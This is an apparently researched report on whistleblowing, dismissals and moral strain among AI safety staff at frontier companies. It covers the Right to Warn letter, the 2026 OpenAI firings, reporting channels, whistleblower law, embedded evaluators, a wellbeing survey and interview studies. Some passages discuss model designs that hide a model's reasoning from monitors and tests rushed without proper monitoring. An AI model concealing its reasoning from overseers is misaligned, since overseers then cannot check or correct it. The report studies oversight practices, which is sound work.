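In July 2024, insiders complained that other OpenAI agreements seemed to require staff to ask permission before reporting concerns to regulators. The company said it had never tried to prevent such reports, and in October 2024 it published its whistleblowing policy, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. In 2025 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it now used non-disparagement terms only when they bound both sides. It acknowledged that its confidentiality clauses could still restrict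 some public statements, but not reports made internally or to regulators.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that, without effective government oversight, insiders were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account. Yet their confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be at fault. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them broke no law. They asked the companies to commit to four things:

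- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism through a person's vested equity;
- to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- to support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may also address the public if they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

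The last request is the most contentious. The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it first. But somebody has to decide when that process has failed, and a company could reasonably fear that an employee who had lost an argument would decide the process had failed.

All four signatories who then worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company to sign openly. Some signatories wrote that they feared retaliation, which is the most likely reason for the anonymity.

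Critics could fairly say that the letter contained few facts. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo made only one specific complaint in the press coverage, which was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 through Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at the time. Platformer suggested that the signatories' agreements might have kept them from saying more. Two years later, Rosie Campbell described much the same event when she testified in the Musk trial, so Kokotajlo's 2024 complaint had some basis.

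### Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, April 2024

Two months before the letter, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the firings followed an internal investigation and that it was unclear what the two had supposedly leaked. Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team, and Izmailov had spent time there before moving to reasoning research.

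Aschenbrenner says he shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, The Free Press Journal reports. Zvi Mowshowitz summarises the rest of his account in *OpenAI #8* and warns that it is only one side. By that account, Aschenbrenner had written a memo criticising OpenAI's security and had refused to sign the staff letter demanding the board's resignation after it dismissed Altman. About 95% of employees signed the letter, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, so refusing would have made him conspicuous.

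OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised had not led to his dismissal, and that it disagreed with his description of its security. Izmailov has given no known public account. Nobody has published the brainstorming document, so outsiders cannot judge whether it contained anything confidential. Sharing it may have been both well meant and against the rules.

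### Korbak, Balesni and Wang, October 2026

On 1 September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source. The fullest account of what followed is a Wall Street Journal article, carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

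Security officers questioned several employees, including Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and asked these three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, as the suspected leaker. He says they wanted to see the researchers' chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the chats were set to delete messages automatically. About a week later, on 1 October, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same hour and fired them.

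OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". Its full statement, reproduced by Financial Express, also referred to a breach of trust that went beyond anything in the researchers' letter. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR all three had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling was not confined to their work with an outside evaluator. The company said it forgives good-faith mistakes, had championed the three researchers' voices, and has never fired anyone for raising concerns. It gave no further details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

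The researchers say they received no written explanation. They deny sharing confidential information outside the company or being The Information's source. Greenblatt also denies leaking. They wrote in their letter that they had followed OpenAI's norms at the time, when staff investigating the Hugging Face break-in had to work out policies as they went. They believe the real reason for their firing was their safety work. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports Balesni's view that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

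The individual cases differ:

| Person | Reason the researcher recalls hearing | Researcher's answer | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He used unsanctioned channels with METR, the nonprofit investigating the break-in | He was OpenAI's technical contact for METR; disappearing messages are normal security practice | Signal was not an approved channel, but its use was not the only reason |
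| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission to speak to Greenblatt, removed company secrets, and kept managers informed | No separate public answer |
| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported the one sensitive email she opened by mistake | The access itself was not a problem |

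OpenAI's answer about Wang is incomplete. If her access was acceptable, the company must have objected to something else, and it has not said what. Balesni wrote that OpenAI should raise any specific concerns with the three directly, but that he did not expect it to.

The two accounts could both be partly right. The researchers may have broken a rule while doing what they considered their jobs, and managers may have enforced it more strictly because they found the three troublesome. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, part of Balesni wished for a more innocent explanation, that it had been "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a 2026 opinion piece by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, points out that OpenAI fired the three two days after an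 accord in which companies promised to work with independent evaluators. That timing looks bad, but the leak investigation had begun weeks earlier and explains it at least as well as the accord does.

Outsiders still do not know what information the three allegedly mishandled, who spoke to The Information, or whether OpenAI punished other employees who used Signal for work. Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives put similar questions to Altman on 29 October and asked for answers by 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). As far as is known, OpenAI has not published a reply.

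Another dismissal, in January 2026, is just as hard to judge from outside. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said that the firing was unrelated to her objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies.

### The claim of a chilling effect

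The three researchers warned in a letter dated 8 October that the firings and the company's statements about them had left former colleagues "afraid to speak and operate" in ways that had been normal a week earlier. They wrote that employees no longer knew what OpenAI allowed, particularly in work with outside experts. Korbak said colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise safety concerns. Wang describes the message to remaining staff as "you could be next, without being told why" in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

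OpenAI denies that the firings had anything to do with speaking out. It replied that debates about safety, often highly critical ones, take place there every day and that it encourages them. It also agreed with the letter that it and the rest of the industry should commit to keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring.

The evidence that staff became more afraid to speak is second-hand and comes from people in open dispute with OpenAI, and nobody has published counts of safety concerns raised before and after October. But that fear would not depend on whose account is right, because even employees who believe OpenAI completely know that three colleagues lost their jobs over sensitive information and don't know exactly what they did wrong. Their safest course is to avoid outsiders altogether. OpenAI could reduce that fear without discussing anyone's case by publishing examples of what staff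 may and may not tell an outside researcher.

The dismissals are also relevant to institutional betrayal if the researchers' version is correct. Korbak says a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building over contact with people he was supposed to talk to. None of the three has described a health condition. Balesni wrote that it was "hard to not become cynical", and in the letter the three said they were immensely proud to have been part of the team, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

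### Reporting concerns inside the company

Staff raise most concerns with a manager first. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times, two OpenAI employees told executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Although how the employees felt is unknown, this episode comes closest of any in these records to moral distress in Jameton's sense, because they apparently knew what ought to happen and the schedule prevented it.

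Employees who can't resolve a concern with their managers can report it through a formal channel, and much depends on who handles the report. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that staff can report to a board member, the chief compliance or risk officer, the legal department, human resources, an outside third party or a public authority. Google DeepMind gave a similar list and added a dedicated ethics officer. Both companies said that the people handling reports can investigate senior managers without asking permission.

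Transformer objected that OpenAI's channels run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company in a dispute. The longer list in the 2025 answers suggests that an employee can avoid the lawyers at first, though not necessarily later. OpenAI also said it had no fixed deadlines for acknowledging or resolving a report, so an employee might wait months without knowing whether anyone was looking into it. Google DeepMind said it promises an acknowledgement within seven days and an outcome within ninety.

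In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), none of eight companies earned a point for acknowledging reports in writing within a week or for offering a right to appeal. Only two earned any points for giving investigators enough independence, expertise and resources. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders, compared the published channels of seven frontier AI companies in *AI labs' internal channels* and found wide differences in what the channels cover, how far they protect people from retaliation, and how independent the review is.

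In an earlier campaign, the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Call on AI Companies* (2025) quoted insiders it had interviewed. One did not know much about their company's procedures and said that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected that an official report would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". The initiative does not say how many people it spoke to, and it campaigns for better channels, so the quotations are not evidence of how common such fears are. Subtle retaliation is a real difficulty, though, because an employee can contest a dismissal but would find it very hard to prove that a dull assignment or a missed promotion was a punishment. The initiative also had a fairly good impression of at least one company's system.

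OpenAI's policy covers pressure to compromise safety standards, as well as credible safety concerns even when no rule has been broken. A complaint about rushed tests would qualify, but it is less clear what the reporting channel could do about it. Whistleblowing procedures exist mainly to uncover misconduct, and an executive who openly decides to spend less on safety research may have done nothing improper. An investigator might have no power to change the budget even after confirming every fact in the report.

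### What the law protects

The most directly relevant statute is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which took effect at the beginning of 2026. It protects certain employees who report dangers and requires some AI companies to set up anonymous reporting channels, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger law, write that a safety disclosure qualifies for protection only if the risk involves more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

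Nadia, the invented tester who got nine days instead of six weeks, might struggle to present what she knows as evidence of a catastrophic risk under this threshold. She worries about biological weapons, which could easily kill more than 50 people, but she knows only that the tests were too short to tell whether the model is dangerous.

No federal whistleblower law specifically covers AI employees. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers government workers, and the laws for private companies cover only particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation or a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. In late September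 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

Two other federal proposals, a June 2026 amendment to the annual defence bill and the draft Great American AI Act, contain similar protections. The draft act would also override state regulation of AI development for three years, as Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* explains. Its final wording would determine whether California's whistleblower protections survive.

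The European Union's Whistleblowing Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law, and in late 2025 the EU launched a secure tool for reporting concerns about AI companies. According to Longterm Wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protections*, the protections linked to the EU's AI Act apply from August 2026. These rules help most when a company has broken EU law. As in America, an employee who only thinks the safety budget is too small has nothing unlawful to report.

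Even a strong whistleblower law might not have covered the conduct at issue in the October dismissals. These laws generally protect reports to authorities or to designated people inside a company, but Korbak and Balesni were talking to private safety organisations. OpenAI's policy has the same limit. The company told the Future of Life Institute that it fully protects outside disclosures, but in the note explaining its answer, it mentioned only government agencies that enforce laws.

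### Outside assessors

Assessors who work inside a company could ease this problem, because staff could show them confidential material without leaking it. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six METR employees access much like its own staff's, including office space and internal tools. *An update on independent evaluators* says the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and Redwood Research, and METR said the company had redacted some of its findings. In November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

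Anthropic has told employees that they should share information with METR, except in certain categories. One of these is model architectures, the internal designs of its models, which the company considers especially likely to leak. The exception is a reasonable commercial precaution, but it covers the subject the three OpenAI researchers had been pressing their employer about. They were worried about designs that would hide a model's reasoning from the people monitoring it. An Anthropic employee worried about such a design could apparently tell METR about the worry but not explain the design.

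OpenAI has not said as clearly in public what its staff may tell assessors. Korbak wants companies to write explicit rules for such conversations, and Wang fears that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Assessors can read logs without anyone's help, but they will probably need a team member to tell them that the team asked for three more weeks and didn't get them.

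## Surveys and therapists' reports

Surveys can reach employees who would never resign publicly or sign an open letter, and therapists may hear things those employees would leave out of a public statement. Nobody appears to have published a survey of stress or moral injury among safety staff at frontier AI companies. The closest is a small survey of people working on several large global problems. Strain was common among respondents, but there is almost nothing in the results about how they regard their employers.

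### The Greenberg survey

Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement website ClearerThinking.org, described the survey in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, recorded in June 2026. His team questioned people who work on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival, such as uncontrolled AI or an engineered pandemic), animal welfare, and building up effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Between about 60 and 110 people answered each question, because some questions were optional and some respondents gave up partway. Rodriguez gives the sample as about 80 in her written summary. Respondents were typically between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

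Respondents chose from a list of psychological difficulties, and at least half picked six or more. They also said whether these difficulties had harmed their work or made them think of leaving. The last two columns of the table are calculations from the published percentages, which the next part explains.

| Response | Share of respondents | 95% interval with 80 respondents | Share if affected people were twice as likely to answer |
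|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off | 68% | 58–78% | 52% |
| Imposter syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough) | 60% | 49–71% | 43% |
| Burnout | 59% | 48–70% | 42% |
| Guilt | 56% | 45–67% | 39% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% | 43–65% | 37% |
| Effectiveness at least moderately hurt | 52% | 41–63% | 35% |
| Considered cutting back or leaving | 45% | 34–56% | 29% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% | 22–42% | 19% |
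| Depression or hopelessness | 29% | 19–39% | 17% |
| Relationship difficulties | 28% | 18–38% | 16% |
| Fear of death | 22% | 13–31% | 12% |

Greenberg said that very few respondents seemed to have a clinical disorder, meaning generalised anxiety disorder or major depression. This surprised Rodriguez, given how many had thought of leaving. Greenberg answered that people can struggle a good deal without having either disorder. That is reasonable, but a low rate of those disorders can't rule out moral injury, since Litz and colleagues look mainly for shame and loss of trust.

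A list also prompts people to mention things they might not have raised themselves. About a third of respondents ticked loneliness and more than a quarter ticked relationship difficulties, but only about 13% brought up these subjects in their own words. Fear of death was ticked by 22% and mentioned unprompted by about 9%. Greenberg did not give the same comparison for guilt or burnout, though the unprompted figures would probably be lower there too. People answering an open question tend to write down only the worst thing, so the true importance of each problem presumably lies between the two figures.

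Some respondents reported that their anxiety fell once they began doing something about the problem, and a couple complained that the survey had no option for saying that the work had improved their mental health. Greenberg thinks that feeling able to do something worthwhile is critical to hope. If so, safety staff whose employers block their work could be worse off than other respondents, because they would lose the activity that made the danger bearable, though nobody has tested this.

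### How far to trust the percentages

Chance alone makes the figures imprecise. If 80 people answered and 45% of them had considered cutting back or leaving, the standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 34% to 56%. With 60 answers, it would run from about 32% to 58%. The intervals for imposter syndrome, burnout, guilt and anxiety overlap almost completely, so their order is not good evidence of which is more common.

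These intervals assume that respondents were a random sample of the people Greenberg wanted to study, but the selection effects that could distort McNally's survey probably apply here too. Suppose that 1,240 people see an invitation and 360 of them, or 29%, have considered cutting back or leaving. If 10% of those 360 respond but only 5% of the other 880 do, there will be 36 respondents from the first group and 44 from the second. The first group would then make up 45% of the 80 respondents, as reported, even though its true share is 29%.

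The survey could also have underestimated the share of people affected. If affected people were half as likely as others to answer, a reported 45% would correspond to a true share of about 62%. The target group also excluded people who had already left these fields because of the strain. Greenberg did not describe how his team recruited respondents, so there is no good way to choose between these possibilities. The true shares they imply span a much wider range than the sampling interval, and a larger survey recruited in the same way would not narrow that range.

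The figures are even less informative about company employees. Greenberg gave no separate results for people working on AI, let alone for those at frontier companies. If, say, 20 of the 80 worked at such companies and 45% of them had considered leaving, the 95% confidence interval for that group would run from about 23% to 67%.

### What the guilt was about

The guilt that 56% reported is weaker evidence of something close to moral injury than it first appears, because the guilt discussed in the interview is mostly about resting. Rodriguez described feeling that rest was undeserved, and quoted a respondent who wrote that "no amount of work registers as enough" because the need in the world is effectively unlimited. She traced some of her own guilt to believing she might be one of the few people who could make a difference, and some of her urge to work harder to wanting admiration.

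Greenberg treats guilt as an alarm that goes off when people believe they have violated a moral standard. He asked whether the standard was sensible in this case, since few people would say that morality requires an 80-hour week. His question would help someone who feels guilty about taking Sunday off, but it would do little for the invented tester Nadia, who signed a summary describing her unfinished tests as complete, because most people would agree with the standard she broke.

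Litz and colleagues include failing to prevent harm among the causes of moral injury, so guilt about resting could arguably qualify if a person believed that each evening off made a catastrophe more likely. That would stretch the term a long way. The guilt would also be unrelated to underinvestment, since a person could feel it at a company that gave its safety teams everything they asked for.

The difficulties for which Greenberg reported results do not include anger, betrayal or loss of trust in leaders. He and Rodriguez talk for more than two hours without discussing resentment of an employer. Rodriguez mentions managers when she says she wants hers to think she works hard. OpenAI comes up once, as an example of a company where working on safety can divide friends, some of whom think such jobs make the danger worse. Respondents may well have had grievances against employers, but no one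 has reported that the survey asked about them.

Respondents' advice to newcomers also focused on what individuals could do. They recommended working at a sustainable pace, keeping friends outside the field and acting on early signs of trouble, such as poor sleep, before burnout sets in. Of the remedies they had tried, they most often named therapy, medication and talking to friends or family as helpful. This is sensible advice for overwork, but it doesn't address the cause of moral injury that Shay had in mind, the conduct of people in authority.

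### Comparison with early-career academia

People concerned about AI risk argued online about the survey. One commenter doubted that work on existential risk is unusually harmful to the people who do it, and compared Greenberg's results with figures for young academics, who also work long hours in a competitive field. The figures came from several studies, including surveys by the journal *Nature* of PhD students and of postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after their doctorate).

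| Difficulty | Greenberg's respondents | Academics | Which academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off | 68% | 78% put work–life balance among their top five concerns | 6,320 PhD students |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% had frequent imposter thoughts | 302 PhD students in Australia |
| Anxiety | 54% | 17% had clinically significant symptoms | PhD students in a pooled analysis |
| Depression or hopelessness | 29% | 24% had clinically significant symptoms of depression | PhD students in a pooled analysis |
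| Loneliness | 32% | 24% were severely or very severely lonely | 222 doctoral researchers around Berlin, during the pandemic |
| Thinking of leaving | 45%, including those who only considered cutting back | 51% had considered leaving over work-related mental health | 7,600 postdocs |

The commenter found these studies with a language model, and a different selection could have given a different impression. Another survey in the same list put anxiety symptoms at 39%, more than double the pooled figure. Most of the rows also compare different things. People can tick "anxiety or worry" on a list with much milder symptoms than a clinical threshold requires, so the 54% and the 17% do not show that anxiety was three times as common among Greenberg's respondents.

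If anything, a fair comparison supports the commenter. Greenberg found very few probable cases of clinical anxiety or depression, while the pooled studies found significant symptoms of anxiety in about a sixth of PhD students and of depression in about a quarter. The postdocs were also more likely to have thought of leaving than Greenberg's respondents were to have thought of leaving or cutting back. But Greenberg gave no exact figure for clinical cases, and his respondents were probably older on average than PhD students.

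The commenter blamed familiar workplace problems, including long hours, poor boundaries, perfectionism and competition for status. People in the field have a motive to overlook these problems, because it is more flattering to attribute their distress to the fate of the world than to a badly run office. If the commenter is right, ordinary remedies should work.

Another commenter replied that academia is a poor benchmark because its troubles have causes that AI safety lacks, such as low pay, too many PhDs and no job security. If people in a comparatively well-funded field are similarly distressed without those causes, something else must be contributing, and the obvious candidate is constant exposure to the possibility of catastrophe. A senior programme manager in the field has suggested that people who do not work especially long hours still burn out because anyone who thinks their work might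 help prevent extinction can always find another reason to keep going.

The first commenter answered that jobs in AI safety are much less secure than outsiders assume. By one estimate, about 1,100 people worked full-time in 2025 at organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety. Training programme organisers expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowship places in 2026. A fellowship may last only a few months, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that many people move between temporary posts. One programme tracked 18 former fellows and found that three (about 17%) were unemployed five months after their extensions ended.

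This answer is persuasive for the field as a whole but less so for staff at frontier AI companies, who mostly have regular and very well-paid jobs. Comparing them with people living from one fellowship to the next would be a useful test. If the two groups are equally strained, job insecurity can't be the main cause. Thinking about catastrophic risk can't be the main cause if company staff are much less strained, since they think about it at least as much. Greenberg's published results do not separate the two groups.

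Both sides also considered two explanations, the stakes and the labour market. A third is the employer's conduct, which could make strain worse in either kind of job. Comparing whole professions would not detect that effect. Researchers would have to compare people who do similar safety work at companies that support it to different degrees.

### What therapists describe

Rodriguez also consulted a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks. In their account, some people feel a kind of high at first, because they have discovered something important and have a part to play in it. Later they can slip into what she calls a "chronic, low-grade emergency state", in which they are always alert to danger, check the news and social media compulsively, and feel unable to stop working. After more time in the field, some alternate between frantic effort and collapse. Others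 become hopeless or nihilistic as they realise the problem is harder than they had thought.

Clients also feel cut off from friends and relatives who find them alarmist or suspect they have joined a cult. Decisions such as whether to have children or save for retirement become painful if the next few years might be the most important of a career. Some clients have fallen out with close friends who share their fears but draw different conclusions. This may affect company staff in particular, because a friend who thinks safety work at OpenAI makes matters worse is accusing them of contributing to a catastrophe. If this is a moral injury risk at all, it is an unusual one, because the accusation comes from outside the institution.

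A psychotherapist who treats people working on AI safety has separately published six short cases, altered so that nobody could recognise the clients. They cover much the same ground:

- Alex, an engineer at a company researching ageing, quits because he expects AI to make his work pointless.
- Bella is terrified of AI and feels worse when her therapist treats the fear as irrational.
- Chang, a researcher at an AI lab, has let AI safety take over his life and has nobody nearby to discuss it with.
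- Dmitry, a student, works on nothing else until he burns out, and does not understand what has happened to him.
- Ezra, a recent graduate, gives up on the field after every organisation he applies to rejects him.
- Francesca, an academic, begins to doubt her own judgement because prominent scientists dismiss the danger.

Chang is the only one of the six who works at an AI lab. He studies what goes on inside models, follows the subject obsessively online, and finds that his family is only mildly curious about it. His case includes no complaint about his employer and no mention of a budget or a rushed release. Neither the six cases nor Rodriguez's reports from the therapists she consulted describe a client who felt betrayed by a company.

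That absence is only weak evidence that such clients are rare. These therapists may have few clients who work at frontier companies. Therapists who disguise cases would also have good reason to leave out a dispute over a particular release, because the client's colleagues could recognise it. Clients who have signed confidentiality agreements may be wary of giving details even in therapy. But if betrayal by employers were the most common complaint among these clients, at least one therapist would probably have mentioned it, even if only in general terms.

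Therapists' reports cannot show how common the strain is. Therapists see only people who have decided to seek help and can afford it, and Rodriguez's account of what they told her is second-hand. Their reports are better evidence of how the strain feels and which treatments fail. Greenberg described the same problem seen in Bella's case when he warned against a standard exercise for anxiety, in which the client weighs the evidence for and against a worry. People who work on existential risk have usually done that already and concluded that the worry is justified.

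A therapist treating an employee who says the company neglects safety has no way of checking the complaint, for example by finding out how many chips the team received. The therapist may be wrong to assume that the client is exaggerating, but accepting the complaint without question could encourage a belief that the company's accounts would not support. Treatment probably has to focus on what the client did, what they could have known at the time and what they want to do next, all of which can be discussed without settling who was right about the budget.

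### Surveys and interviews of company insiders

Surveys of people who build AI mostly ask about risk and speaking up, and very little about health. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a survey by Movchan Agency, a commercial firm, in which 82% of "AI workers" said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting because raising a concern felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once. When asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted by the industry and 40% mentioned fear of losing equity.

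The headline figure is less informative than it looks because the question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy. An engineer who let an exaggerated sales claim pass would count alongside one who said nothing about a dangerous model. "AI workers" is also a much broader group than safety staff. The reasons for keeping quiet are plausible, given OpenAI's former threat to cancel equity. Mousicos adds that 72% would support a memorandum to pause AI capability. Keeping quiet in a meeting is at most a potentially morally injurious event, and presumably a minor one for most people. The survey provides no evidence that anyone suffered lasting harm.

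Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, filmed interviews with people who work or used to work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade had recorded 22 interviews and published 12. Palisade admits that the group is unrepresentative because it approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree, and members of safety teams are over-represented. Having so many safety staff in the group makes the interviews less useful for describing the companies but more useful for learning about safety staff.

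Most of Smartmania's report on the interviews concerns danger. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high, and says he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, invites viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI lab pays her. Jeffrey Ladish, the only one of the twelve to have worked at Anthropic, left because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight.

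Nanda's remark is the most relevant to moral strain, because his stated reason for staying depends on a belief that evidence could overturn. People other than those Palisade filmed share these fears. In a December 2024 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the median estimate was 10%, as in the 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. The 2024 survey received 1,489 responses, from only about a tenth of those invited.

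An older set of interviews comes closer to the complaint about underinvestment. Gladstone AI, a company that wrote a 2024 report on AI risks for the US State Department, spoke to employees of leading AI labs. Sumability's *AI Lab Workers Flag Safety Gaps as U.S. Policies Lag*, which appears to summarise press coverage of the report, lists worries that the labs did not give safety enough priority and that their incentives led to risky decisions. Employees also feared losing their influence if they spoke out. Staying silent to keep the influence that justifies staying could well produce moral distress. But the summary does not give the number of employees or describe how they were coping, so it is evidence that the complaint exists, but not of its effects.

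Since the interviews it quoted in *Call on AI Companies*, the AI Whistleblower Initiative has compiled a set of whistleblower cases with the campaign group Blueprint for Free Speech. The set includes summaries of 16 anonymous cases from March 2025 to February 2026, which concern AI safety risks and leadership at Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The summaries record how each case ended and, where known, what support the person received. All 16 cases involve people who took a concern to the public or a regulator, so they omit anyone who raised one internally and gave up.

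AIWI is also running what may be the first survey designed specifically for staff at frontier companies. Any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta can answer a five-minute set of questions and an optional ten-minute set. The questions cover which concerns employees know of, what stops them from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels people use. The ethics board at Coventry University approved the design. AIWI promises a report, but it appears not to have published any results yet, and it has not said how many people have responded.

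Every question is optional, including the one about which company respondents work for, so that they can stay anonymous. To keep out people who only pretend to work at an AI company, the researchers plan to control how people reach the survey, ask trivial questions that only an insider could answer, and look for contradictory answers. The invitation also says that they monitor metadata on how people complete the survey, yet it promises "no metadata collection". These may be different kinds of data, but an employee who recently saw three colleagues lose their jobs after a leak investigation might want an explanation before taking part.

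People who trust a whistleblowing organisation enough to answer its questions are likely to have more concerns than their colleagues. Blank answers to the company question will make employers difficult to compare, though AIWI says it does not intend to compare or rank them. The published topics do not include health, trust in leaders or whether an unresolved concern still troubles the person months later, so the results are unlikely to measure moral injury.

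## Interview studies of AI ethics and responsible AI staff

Greenberg's survey and the therapists' reports contain little about how an employer might add to the strain. Researchers have studied this more closely in a related field, responsible AI, where staff try to make AI products fair, explainable and respectful of privacy, for example by checking whether a hiring tool marks down women. Interviews with these staff are the closest peer-reviewed research on the subject, because comparable interviews with safety staff are hard to find.

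AI ethics and safety staff both look for faults in products that other teams want to launch, and both usually depend on someone else to fix what they find. But ethics staff mostly worry about discrimination that is already happening, sometimes to people like themselves, while safety staff often worry about a catastrophe that may never come. Safety staff at frontier companies also tend to work for executives who say publicly that they share the worry. Ethics staff have probably had the weaker position, so safety staff may face smaller obstacles than they have, but the same obstacle could be more distressing to someone who thinks everyone's life is at stake.

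*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people doing this work. The search terms included "safety" and "red teaming" (playing an attacker to find out what harm a model can do), but the studies most often covered testing for fairness, making models' decisions understandable and writing documentation.

### Responsibility without authority

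For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, most of them in the United States, in late 2019. Fourteen worked on responsible AI by themselves. Eleven did the work as volunteers, on top of their paid jobs. A volunteer can hardly overrule a product team, and one interviewee said that new issues met with the question "Whose job is this?" Several thought their seniority was the only reason colleagues listened to them. Some volunteers investigated models that were already being prepared for release, sometimes at a risk to their careers. In several cases, the company created a paid team only after seeing their results.

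Rakova and colleagues then took their early findings to a workshop, where 13 small groups discussed what would help. Several groups wanted people at many levels to have a veto that could stop a system and that no other consideration could override. The groups considered this power to delay a system more basic than any method for making it fairer.

Companies have since hired more people for these jobs but have not necessarily given them authority. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours observing talks and conferences. They found that ethics staff generally could not require changes before a launch and had to persuade people to make them. One interviewee, called Kate in the paper, avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told product teams she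 was there to help them make a better product. Another, Ayesha, said she had to message engineers often enough to get something done but not so often that she annoyed them.

Dave had started the ethics programme at his previous company. He left because he expected to be the one who would see any problem around a launch and have to blow the whistle, and he realised that nothing protected him. He said that people in such jobs have to tell teams to cancel products but are often too junior to make that decision. Being asked for a judgement without having the power to act on it could easily lead to moral distress.

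### Launches, metrics and sympathetic managers

Ali and colleagues found that product managers controlled the time and money for ethics work, while leaders set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations. Sam, who had left a large technology company, said nobody was hostile to her suggestions, but they told her, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Teams often consulted ethics staff after training the model, when any serious objection meant a much longer delay than it would have at the design stage.

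Companies also judged teams by numbers that ethics work rarely improves, such as revenue or monthly users. James, an intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged, had to look for proof that the company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by restricting it. He never saw anyone there find such concrete evidence. The people Rakova and colleagues interviewed described translating their work into clicks, new users and customer losses, measures that did not suit the work. Safety staff may find such measures even harder to meet, because quarterly figures don't show disasters that were prevented.

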